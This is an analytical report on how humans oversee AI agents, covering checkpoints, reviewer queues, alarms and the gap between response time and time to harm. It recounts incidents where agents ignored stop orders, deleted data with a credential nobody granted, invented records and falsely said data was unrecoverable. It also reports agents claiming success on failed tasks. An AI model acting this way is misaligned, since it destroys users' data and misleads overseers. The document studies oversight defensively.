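A rule can limit both time and actions by halting the agent at whichever limit comes first, say ten minutes or 25 actions. An agent that takes 2.5 actions a minute reaches both limits together, while one that takes 12 a minute has to stop after about two minutes. The time between checkpoints therefore shortens automatically as agents speed up. The rule would still miss an agent that does a lot of work in one command, so a separate stop before consequential actions would also be useful.

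Clock-based checkpoints also occur whether or not the person has anything to decide. Guo and colleagues sorted their users into four groups: those who rarely stepped in, those who stepped in late and finished the task themselves, those who took over often, and those who made brief corrections early and then handed control back. People stepped in to correct errors, to get past things like drop-down menus that the agent couldn't handle, or to express a preference they hadn't thought to mention. One participant realised that the brand of toothpaste mattered only after seeing the agent's choices.

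The moments when a user would want to step in don't come at regular intervals. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict these moments, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. An agent that asks at well-chosen moments could go longer between checkpoints than one that stops at fixed intervals, and still give its user better control. But predictions based on past behaviour will miss errors that people don't usually notice, so it would still be sensible to set a maximum interval.

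### What people do while an agent runs

The checkpoint interval measures only how long the agent works, not whether the person watches closely or leaves the room during that time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. They asked each person to describe two or three recent waits rather than their general habits.

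Ten of the 12 participants said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One saw it looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. But 11 also switched to other work during waits, and seven looked at their phones or social media. Watching often felt like a waste of time, and most found the agent's record of its work hard to follow. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

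Much of the difficulty came from not knowing how long a wait would last. One participant said it could be five seconds or an hour. In *AgentTime*, the same agent took anywhere from 10 to 177 minutes on the same kind of task. This unpredictability is a good argument for fixed checkpoints. Someone who knows the agent will stop after ten minutes can do something else until then, which is hard to do when it might finish at any moment.

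Pu and colleagues also cite an old guideline from research on computer delays that people lose attention after about ten seconds. If that is right, even Claude Code's median turn is long enough for many users to stop paying attention. When they return at the checkpoint, they have to reconstruct what they missed before they can decide anything.

As a remedy, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent. It follows the agent's work, points out decisions the agent made without being asked, and lets the user think through ideas without changing the running task. In a test, 16 people built a web application and generated a video with and without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time switching away and more often noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent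 was doing.

With the same five-minute interval between checkpoints, one person might follow the agent throughout and be able to interrupt after two minutes, while another arrives at the end and starts reading from the beginning. The interval is a good measure of the worst case, in which nobody looks at the agent until it stops, but it probably understates how much control an attentive user has.

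### How many agents one person can serve

People often fill the wait by starting another agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's data to count how many Codex agents people ran at once during a week of June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two at the same time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

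Research on supervising robots offers a way to estimate how many agents a person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich called this number fan-out. Suppose a robot can work alone for *N* minutes before it needs attention, and each time it needs *I* minutes of an operator's time. After dealing with one robot, the operator has *N* minutes until it needs help again, which is long enough to serve *N* ÷ *I* others. Including the first robot, this gives:

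*fan-out* = 1 + *N* ÷ *I*

Olsen and Wood later defined fan-out as the time a robot is active divided by the time the operator spends on it. This matches the earlier definition if the robot keeps working while the operator gives it instructions.

For a coding agent, *N* could be the 4.3 minutes of an average *TraceLab* request. If the developer needs two minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, fan-out is 1 + 4.3 ÷ 2, or about three agents. Three was also the most common number of parallel sessions among the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, though the match depends on the assumed two minutes. By the same formula, someone who keeps three such agents constantly busy has at most 2.15 minutes for each request, enough to read about 510 words. Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per prompt in Anthropic's sessions, so this person would leave nearly four-fifths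 of the text unread.

With five agents, the time per request falls to about 65 seconds. If the developer read all 2,400 words, which takes ten minutes, fan-out would drop to 1.4, so the developer could oversee only one agent.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators of several drones, argued that the formula is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, has to remember what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Adding this waiting time *W* gives:

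*fan-out* = 1 + *N* ÷ (*I* + *W*)

If each coding agent loses one more minute this way, the developer can manage 1 + 4.3 ÷ 3, or about 2.4 agents. In practice that means two, because with a third, either the agent would regularly sit idle or the developer would have to skim.

In robot research, *N* is how long an operator can neglect a robot before its performance drops too far, whereas the checkpoint interval is how long an operator actually leaves an AI agent alone. Using the interval as *N* makes sense only after someone has shown that the agent can safely run that long. Otherwise, if a company lengthens the interval from 4.3 to 43 minutes, the formula gives 22 agents instead of three, although the agents have become no more reliable.

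Heavy users may already be beyond what the formula supports. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's Codex agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but at the 99th percentile they ran for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Someone who spent a ten-hour workday only overseeing these agents would have about eight and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

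Agents can reduce the load by asking only for what they can't find out themselves. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) built a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. Each agent can look for a missing piece of information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The best choice for one agent depends on what the others need, so no ranking that scores each agent separately can be optimal. In simulations, their method of weighing agents in pairs cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules.

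The model assumes the person's answers are always correct, so it covers delays but not mistakes. It also shows why counting questions can be misleading, since an agent can send many questions without reaching a checkpoint if it keeps working after each one.

### More agents without more control

ParallelPilot, a tool that Long and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to raise the number of agents a developer can supervise. One part helps the developer plan tasks and their dependencies, another logs each agent's work, and a dashboard shows which agents are waiting for input. In the interviews, developers said they overlooked agents that had stalled or asked a question, and forgot which window belonged to which task. One developer who ran five or six agents at a time described answering their questions or redirecting them almost constantly.

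The 16 developers who tested the tool reported that keeping track took less effort and that they switched contexts less, and 14 of them preferred it to their usual setup. They were also 63% faster, but their sense of control did not improve significantly.

Fan-out may explain why the study detected no improvement in control. A dashboard helps a developer notice sooner that an agent needs help and recall faster what it was doing, so one person can serve more agents. It does much less to speed up judging whether the agent's code is right. If the developer uses the time saved to start another agent, each agent gets no more scrutiny than before. The study also had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and it relied on the developers' own impressions of their control.

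When a developer runs too many agents to keep track of, checkpoints limit the harm from overlooking one. An agent waiting for approval stays where it is, so the developer only loses some time, whereas an agent that is still running can go on doing damage. However, Long and colleagues' interviewees ran several agents largely because they disliked waiting, and an agent stopped at an unanswered prompt creates the idle time they wanted to avoid. The temptation to switch the prompts off grows with the number of agents.

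## The case for comparing response time with time to harm

Once an agent is running, anyone who wants to stop a mistake has a deadline, and none of the four metrics includes it. Action rates and reading load describe how much work the overseer has. Whether a rescue succeeds depends on two durations, and live intervention can work only if the first is shorter than the second:

*response time* < *time to harm*

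Both clocks start at the first visible sign of the problem. Response time has several parts, so the full condition is:

*time to notice* + *time to understand* + *time to decide* + *time for the stop to take effect* < *time to harm*

Suppose an agent announces that it will email a price list to 200 customers, and the list has last year's prices. The agent spends 90 seconds preparing the messages and then sends them all at once. One overseer is watching, and another is working in a different window.

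| Stage | Watching | In another window |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Understand | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stop takes effect | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 55 seconds | 105 seconds |

The first overseer stops the emails with 35 seconds to spare, and the second is 15 seconds late. If the stop took 50 seconds instead of five, because a typed message had to wait for a running command, the first overseer would also be late. The agent's action rate, its text and its checkpoint interval are the same in all three cases.

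Response time and time to harm both vary in practice, so an overseer has a probability of responding in time, and averages can mislead. An overseer who is equally likely to respond in 20, 40, 60 or 240 seconds takes 90 seconds on average. If harm comes after two minutes, that average is fast enough, but the overseer still responds too late one time in four.

An approval prompt meets the same condition. The action can't happen until the person agrees to it, so the time to harm is as long as the person needs.

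### Plants, cars and stock markets

Other industries have designed around this comparison for decades. In refineries and chemical plants, engineers call the available time the process safety time. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, defines it as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety system doesn't act. Engineers can often calculate it in advance, for example from how fast pressure builds in a sealed vessel. Process safety time starts at the failure, so part of it may have passed before an operator notices a problem.

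A common rule of thumb allows an automatic safety system no more than half the process safety time. Many companies count an operator's response as protection only if the operator has at least 10 minutes to act. Britain's nuclear regulator expects designers not to rely on human action in roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault. In the simulator experiment that Reising and Montgomery describe, operators needed about 49 seconds per alarm, so the 10- and 30-minute allowances are about 12 and 37 times as long as the measured time. The margin leaves room for slow responses, for several alarms at once, and for the plant to react.

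In research on automated driving, the time budget is the time between the car's request that the driver take over and the point where the automation can no longer cope, for example because of an obstacle in the lane. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20. Drivers with a phone in their hands took longer. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, drivers normally have at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts slowing to a stop.

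Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers taking over from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so timing only how fast they take the wheel misses part of the response. Response time also depends on the time available. When Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds to take over instead of seven, the drivers reacted sooner but drove worse. An overseer with ten seconds may likewise press stop quickly without understanding what the agent is doing, which matters if stopping the task halfway is also dangerous.

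In automated trading, losses can build faster than any person can respond. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital was running new trading software on only seven of its eight servers because a technician had missed one. When the market opened at 9:30, old code on the eighth began sending orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

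The first sign had come much earlier, at 8:01, when Knight's systems sent staff the first of 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error in the order router. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. After the first email, the firm had 89 minutes before trading began, probably enough to find one outdated server, but its response took about 134 minutes. Staff also made the problem worse during trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly.

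Nobody could have approved Knight's orders one by one at an average of about 1,500 a second, but that rate leaves out the hour and a half of warning the firm had. American rules already required brokers to have automatic checks that block bad orders before they reach the market, and the Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

### Three agent incidents

By 6:01 PM, Summer Yue had noticed that her OpenClaw agent was deleting her email and had ordered it to stop, but she had no stop command that worked. In the screenshots Willison describes, the agent's commands included comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old" while she was sending her orders.

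Yue's messages may have failed because of their wording. OpenClaw treats certain messages as commands to abort the running task. A change to its code, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, added phrases such as "stop openclaw" to a test that had listed only single words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait". Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". OpenClaw's help page now lists all three phrases.

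AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the case to 23 February, and the Openclaw Newsletter places the longer list in release 2026.2.24. If the wording caused the failure, "stop" alone at 6:01 might have worked where three longer orders did not. The fix also works only when the phrase is the whole message, so someone who types "stop, those are the wrong emails" could have the same problem.

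Yue's response took at least three minutes, plus the run to her computer. The deletions had already started, so a faster stop would have saved some emails but not all.

The Replit case is harder to time. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how the investor Jason Lemkin spent days building an application with Replit's coding agent and wrote his most important limits in capital letters. On day nine, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and added four thousand made-up users. Huang doesn't give the hour or minute of the deletion or of Lemkin's response, so nobody can use this account to compare response time with time to harm.

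Lemkin seems to have had no notice of the deletion, since he was asking about recovery after it happened. His instructions in capital letters didn't force the model to pause. The agent also told him, falsely, that the data was unrecoverable. A deletion isn't permanent while a usable backup exists, so an owner who believes such a claim may stop looking and lose recoverable data.

The best-documented fast deletion took place on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with one request to Railway, the company that hosted them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had been working on a problem in a test environment, and that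 the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds. At average reading speed, Crane could have read about 36 words in that time, with no time left to decide or to stop anything. Interrupting the agent after it sent the request would probably not have helped either. As Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog, the company's programming interface (API) ran deletions as soon as it received them and had no undo.

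The agent carried out the deletion with a long-lived access token that it had found earlier on a developer's machine. Someone watching closely might have questioned why it was using a credential that nobody had given it for this task. The nine seconds don't include the search for the token, so the time to harm was somewhat longer for a very attentive overseer.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. This was fast for a person but far too slow to prevent harm from a deletion through the API as it then worked. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its website. If the agent had deleted the volume there, Crane would have had almost all of that time left when he raised the alarm.

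### How much warning an alarm can give

An automatic alarm can shorten the time to notice. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and tests it on 361 desktop tasks. The agent fully solved 290 of them. In 64 of its 71 failures, it ended by claiming success, so waiting for it to report trouble would not have revealed those 64 failures.

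CURA looks for signs such as phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning, unusually long output, and repeated visits to the same screens. It combines them into a score *S* for each step and keeps a running total *W*:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + *S* − 0.5)

Normal steps bring the total back towards zero, while several suspicious ones in a row push it up. The alarm goes off when *W* reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, so they could limit false alarms without needing examples of failure.

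| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures detected | Median warning | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 3 minutes |

The times in the last column are estimates. A step here is one action on the screen, such as a click. The agent made roughly 9,100 model calls for 6,883 actions, or about 1.3 calls per action, and a typical call took 6.8 to 7.6 seconds. An action therefore took nine or ten seconds, and 31 actions took about five minutes, not counting time for screenshots and tools.

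The total running time gives an upper estimate. The main batch of 347 tasks took 2.2 hours on 34 virtual machines, or about 13 minutes of machine time per task. An average task has 19 actions, so this is 41 seconds per action, including planning and set-up. At that rate, 31 actions would take 21 minutes. The real figure is probably in between.

Even the lower estimate, five minutes, might be just enough for someone who responds to the alarm immediately. People using the original display in the last Magentic-UI study took about four and a half minutes when they caught a wrong answer.

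The median covers only the failures that set off the alarm. At the 10% limit, 58% of failures did not set it off, so only about one failure in five came with at least 31 steps of warning. The alarm missed every failure in the document editor and media player and detected only 22% of those in the browser. These failures tended to be short and showed no obvious struggle. PocketOS's nine-second deletion would probably also have been too quick for the alarm to detect.

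CURA also measures warning time from the alarm to the end of the run. An agent might send the wrong file at step 10, set off the alarm at step 20 and finish at step 51. CURA's results would record 31 steps of warning, although the alarm came ten steps after the harm.

Kumar and colleagues also tested what a supervisor could do with the alarm. They reran 70 of the failed tasks at the most sensitive setting and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, correct the agent whenever the alarm went off. The agent then completed 23 of them. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and a model can read a screen much faster than a person. The experiment therefore suggests that an alarm can come early enough to be useful, but not that a human overseer would have saved the same 23 tasks.

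### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

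Article 14 sets no maximum response time, minimum warning time or limit on an agent's speed. A regulator might still decide that a stop button that takes three minutes to work doesn't allow effective oversight.

It does require a kind of checkpoint for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. There may be exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

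None of these requirements applies yet. Under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

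Many agents won't be covered. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act. An assistant that tidies an inbox probably isn't one, even though Yue's case shows how much it can destroy.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They also find that the Act doesn't clearly require the organisations that use these systems to implement the provider's oversight measures. If they are right, a provider could specify a two-minute delay before every payment, and a customer might be free to leave it switched off.

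### When nobody knows the deadline

The strongest objection to comparing the two durations is that time to harm is often known only afterwards. PocketOS's data seemed to be gone after nine seconds, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered it. By the strict definition, the database was never irreversibly damaged. But PocketOS had already gone without its data and started rebuilding records by hand, and the recovery couldn't restore that lost time.

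People can also disagree about when to start measuring time to harm. It was 89 minutes from Knight's first email but close to zero from the first bad order. An analyst can choose the first figure to blame the staff or the second to blame the software.

Time to harm also varies from action to action. In one session, an agent might edit a backed-up file, which leaves days to undo the change, and then send an email that nobody can recall. An average of the two times would be meaningless. A company that wants one figure for the whole agent would have to use the shortest time, which makes almost every agent with access to email look impossible to oversee.

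Gradual harm may have no single deadline. Huang mentions an Amazon coding tool that decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which triggered a 13-hour outage. Customers might not mind the first minute of an outage, but they might lose some sales in the first hour and miss a delivery by evening. Reasonable people could put the time to harm at any of these points.

One answer is to choose the largest loss that an organisation would accept and calculate how soon it would get there:

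*time to harm* = *acceptable loss* ÷ *loss per minute*

If Knight had been willing to lose $50 million, its staff would have had about five minutes to respond at the average rate of loss. The same calculation works for harm measured in money, emails or hours of downtime, as long as someone can estimate the rate while the harm is still building up.

Comparing response time with time to harm doesn't work when no single action looks wrong. Huang imagines a record of 47 approved operations that doesn't show where they are leading. Without a visible sign of trouble, there is no starting point for measuring either duration, so the two can't be compared. A regular review of the agent's overall results would be more useful.

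### Making the deadline longer

An overseer needs only a safe minimum time to harm for each class of action, not the exact time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives payments, deletions and sent messages as examples of irreversible actions, and treats work in an isolated test environment as reversible. A company could assume that irreversible actions do permanent damage immediately, and allow more time for reversible ones. It would have to label actions correctly, which is difficult, but it wouldn't have to predict each incident.

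Where the minimum is too short, the company can add a delay:

*delay needed* = *slow response time* − *shortest time to harm*

Suppose overseers stop a bad deletion within five minutes in 95% of cases, and a deletion takes nine seconds. The software should then hold each deletion for at least 4 minutes and 51 seconds and tell the overseer that it is waiting. The company could measure response time by running unannounced drills in which an agent proposes a harmless but obviously wrong action, and timing how long people take to stop it.

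Railway made a much larger change after the PocketOS incident. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), announced on 1 May, made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on the website. This increased the time to harm from nine seconds to 48 hours, a factor of 19,200. The same agent could still make the same number of calls, write the same text and run for as long between checkpoints, so all four metrics would be unchanged, although the customer would have a far better chance of saving the database.

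Overseers need time to stop an irreversible action, such as sending an email, before it happens. Holding emails in a drafts folder or payments in a queue gives them that time.

Delays have drawbacks. A five-minute wait before every payment is a nuisance for a shop that refunds hundreds of customers a day. Keeping deleted data for two days is awkward if a customer asked for it to be deleted.

A delay also has to cover every route to the action, which Railway's original 48-hour window did not. And someone has to discover the mistake before the delay ends. Customers will complain about a missing live database within minutes, but a company might not notice that an old archive is gone until its next audit, long after the 48 hours are over.

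## Where the metrics disagree on the same session

A company can score the same agent session with every metric and get contradictory answers about whether anyone could have stopped the agent. The four sessions below were constructed to produce such contradictions, so they show how each metric can mislead but not how often it does.

### Four constructed sessions

Some inputs are measured, meaning that someone recorded them in real sessions or a real incident. The rest are invented.

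- A coding agent fixes tests for 30 minutes in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the project with no internet access (invented). It takes 12 actions a minute, the typical pace in the logs of Zhu and colleagues (measured), with 100 words of text per action (invented). Its user responds in 1.4 minutes, the median wait for those developers' next message (measured).
- An inbox agent reads mail for 18 minutes and then permanently deletes 200 emails, using ten commands 12 seconds apart. It takes 30 actions in 20 minutes, with 40 words each (all invented). Its user needs three minutes to stop it, which is the least that Summer Yue needed (measured).
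- A research agent works from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., as one did for an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (measured). It takes 2.5 actions a minute with 240 words each (both measured averages). At 4:38 it writes that it will buy a dataset, and at 4:40 it pays $3,000 to the wrong supplier. Its user wakes at 7:30 (invented).
- Ten agents manage customers' accounts, each at 2.5 actions a minute (measured). Every 25 minutes on average, each agent asks the same reviewer to approve a refund, then carries on with other work. A request has 150 words and takes two minutes to review on average. If nobody answers within five minutes, the software pays the refund (all invented).

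Each metric also needs a limit. The limit for actions is six a minute (invented), which leaves a person ten seconds for each one. The limit for irreversible actions is one every ten minutes, borrowed from the control-room target for alarms. The limit for text is 238 words a minute, the average reading speed, and the limit for checkpoints is ten minutes (invented).

| | Sandbox agent | Inbox agent | Overnight agent | Ten agents |
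|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute (limit 6) | 12: over | 1.5: within | 2.5: within | 25: over |
| Irreversible actions per ten minutes (limit 1) | 0: within | 5: over | 0.02: within | 4: over |
| Words to read per minute (limit 238) | 1,200: over | 60: within | 600: over | 60: within |
| Minutes between checkpoints (limit 10) | 30: over | 20: over | 420: over | 2.5: within |
| Response time | 1.4 minutes | 3 minutes | nearly 3 hours | 10 minutes on average |
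| Time to harm | no lasting harm | under 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Can the person step in? | Yes | No | No | Usually not |

Comparing response time with time to harm gives the right answer in every column, but only because those two durations determine the outcome. The sessions therefore test only the other four metrics.

Little is at stake in the sandbox session, because the user can interrupt the agent at any time and throw the copy away. Only the count of irreversible actions shows this. Three other metrics give false alarms, because the agent acts twice as fast as a person can check, produces text that would take two and a half hours to read, and runs for half an hour without stopping. But the count is reliable only if the sandbox is sealed. If the sandbox contained a working password for the live database, the count would stay at zero until the agent used it.

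The inbox agent's action rate and reading load make it look easy to oversee. Reporting the peak rate wouldn't help, because the deletions come at only five a minute. A user who stopped the agent one minute after the first deletion would lose 120 of the 200 emails, and one who waited three minutes would lose them all. The rate of irreversible actions gives a correct warning when measured over the 20-minute session, but averaged over an eight-hour day, the same ten deletions come to 0.2 per ten minutes, well within the limit.

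The checkpoint interval also gives a correct warning about the inbox agent, but meeting the limit wouldn't have saved any emails. At a checkpoint after 10 minutes, the overseer would see the agent still reading mail, and at one after 20 minutes, they would see an empty inbox.

For the overnight agent, the action rate and the rate of irreversible actions both make the session look safer than it was, because one payment in 1,050 actions hardly affects any average. Reading load correctly indicates a problem, but for the wrong reason, since the user would have slept through the payment even if the agent had written one word an hour. The checkpoint interval measures the real problem, which is that nobody is there for seven hours.

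Enforcing the ten-minute limit would be a poor remedy because the agent would stop at 10:10 p.m. and wait until morning. If the software held only payments, the agent could work until 4:40 and leave one decision for 7:30. The count of irreversible actions is useful after all, because it shows how many decisions such a hold would create.

The ten agents together take 25 actions a minute, which exceeds the limit, but the reviewer sees only 0.4 of those actions a minute. The rate of irreversible actions gives a better warning. Reading load and the time between requests are both falsely reassuring. A request arrives every two and a half minutes and takes two minutes to review, so the reviewer seems to have time to spare. The requests aren't strictly checkpoints, because the agents keep working, but a company might well report them as such.

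### Why a reviewer with spare time is late

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a simple capacity test in which the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewer time available. If review persistently takes more time than that, oversight becomes nominal. The ten agents pass this test because their 24 requests an hour take 48 minutes to review, which keeps the reviewer busy 80% of the time.

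Yet the average request takes ten minutes to clear. In the simplest queueing model, M/M/1, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is:

*W* = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

Requests arrive at a rate *λ* of 0.4 per minute, and a busy reviewer completes them at a rate *μ* of 0.5 per minute. The difference is 0.1, so *W* is ten minutes, with eight spent waiting and two in review.

A short argument gives the same answer. A new request has to wait for the *L* requests ahead of it to be reviewed, and then for its own review. Each review takes two minutes on average, so the request stays for *W* = 2 + 2*L* minutes on average. Since 0.4 requests arrive a minute and each stays *W* minutes on average, *L* = 0.4*W*. Substituting gives *W* = 2 + 0.8*W*, so *W* is 10 minutes and *L* is 4.

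The reviewer's 12 free minutes an hour don't prevent this, because they occur when no requests are waiting. When four requests arrive together, the last one waits about six minutes, even if the reviewer was free beforehand.

Adding agents makes the delay grow slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Agents | Reviewer busy | Average time to clear a request | Requests that take over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
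| 5 | 40% | 3.3 minutes | 22% |
| 8 | 64% | 5.6 minutes | 41% |
| 10 | 80% | 10 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 88% | 17 minutes | 74% |
| 12 | 96% | 50 minutes | 90% |
| 13 | over 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

The last column uses the model's probability that a request takes longer than *t* minutes, which is *e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*). With ten agents, the software would pay 61% of refunds before the reviewer answered. The true share would be somewhat lower if expired requests left the queue, since the reviewer would then have less to do.

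### What the queueing model assumes

The first M in M/M/1 means requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The second means review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The 1 means there is one reviewer. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive, never takes a break, and has been working long enough for the queue's average length to level off.

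The result depends a good deal on these assumptions. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average time would fall from ten minutes to six. If requests came in clumps, with gaps twice as variable as the model assumes, the average would rise to about 22 minutes by Kingman's formula, a standard approximation.

The average time from request to answer also depends on whether agents stop working while they wait. Agents that stop can't add to the queue until they get an answer. If ten such agents each worked for 25 minutes on average between getting an answer and asking again, the average would be about 4.5 minutes. M/M/1 suits the refund agents better because they keep working while they wait and may ask again.

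AI can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait, as *Queue & AI* (2026) finds in a model of a team that handles tasks either manually or with AI help. The same thing happens in the refund case if we change the review times so that nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes ten. The average review falls from 2 minutes to 1.9, but the average wait rises from eight minutes to about nine, because the occasional long review delays every review behind it.

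### What shortens the wait

Adding a second reviewer reduces delays far more than the workload suggests. When two people share one queue, the average time to clear a request falls from ten minutes to about 2.4, and the proportion of requests taking over five minutes falls from 61% to 12%. Each reviewer is then busy only 40% of the time, and a manager might mistake the idle time for waste.

Putting urgent requests first also helps. If one request in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, the urgent ones take 3.7 minutes on average, while the others take 10.7 minutes instead of 10. Somebody still has to label the urgent ones correctly, and Wang and colleagues found that a fixed score for each request isn't always enough.

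The easiest way to clear requests sooner is to review each one faster. If the reviewer spends one minute on each request instead of two, the average time to clear a request falls from ten minutes to 1 minute 40 seconds. That sixfold drop gives a reviewer under pressure a strong reason to rush. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' time per application led to fewer searches and more patents granted, with lower average validity.

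*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, treats approvals as this kind of queue. It counts a human approval as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time within which someone could still undo the action. This test is close to comparing response time with time to harm, but it leaves out the time the review takes. With a nine-minute window for undoing a refund, the refund queue would pass the test because its average wait is eight minutes, even though the average answer comes after ten.

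Besanson also requires the software to deny any request that nobody answers in time. For example, a purchase of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for approval. In the refund queue, 37% of requests take longer than ten minutes. Denying them would prevent bad payments but also block many good ones. An employer might soon feel pressure to change the default to "allow".

### Better scores without better control

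Each metric can improve while the person's chance of stopping the agent stays the same or falls. Most of the changes that cause this are made for good reasons, so it can happen without bad faith.

Batching tool calls reduces the number of actions an agent takes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a feature that lets Claude write one script that makes 20 or more tool calls. In its example, a user asks which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. Without the feature, Claude requests each person's expenses separately and reads more than 2,000 items. With it, a script fetches and adds up the expenses, and Claude sees only the names of the two or three people who overspent. The script saves time and reduces how much Claude has to read, without making anyone worse off.

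If the inbox agent put its ten deletion commands into one script, its actions would fall from 30 to 21 and its irreversible actions from ten to one, or 0.5 per ten minutes, which is within the limit. But the script could delete all 200 emails in a few seconds instead of nearly two minutes, so a user who might have saved some of them would lose them all. Counting the operations inside the script would correct the score. Anthropic's feature makes this possible because it marks each call as coming from inside a script, but an ordinary shell script usually leaves no comparable record.

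Relabelling actions as reversible lowers the count of irreversible actions. If the company reclassifies email deletion as reversible because its mail service has a trash folder, the inbox agent's score drops from 5 to 0. The new label is correct if deleted emails stay in that folder for 30 days, which gives the user far longer to act. But if the agent's commands bypass the folder, the emails still can't be recovered. The company can check by deleting a few test emails the way the agent does and trying to restore them.

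Honest labellers can still differ widely on which actions are safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. A company that switched from the cautious labels to the pragmatic ones would cut the number of actions counted as needing attention from 80 to 38, with no change in what the agent did. Turan chose mostly hard cases and used no human labellers, so the gap could be quite different in practice.

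Shorter logs reduce reading load. If the sandbox agent's display showed 10 words per action instead of 100, the load would fall from 1,200 words a minute to 120, and a reader could keep up. The software company Tessl describes on its blog a Claude Code update of this kind, which replaced a list of the files the agent had read with a count and moved the details behind a keyboard toggle.

Claude Code also stopped showing summaries of the model's thinking by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Boris Cherny (bcherny), who works on the product, called hiding the thinking "a UI-only change" and said most people don't look at it. He may well be right about that, but the change only reduces how much an overseer has to read and doesn't make the agent any easier to stop.

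A prompt before each of the sandbox agent's 360 actions would cut the time between checkpoints from 30 minutes to about five seconds, but the prompts would give no protection if the user approved them all by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test, paid participants rejected about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

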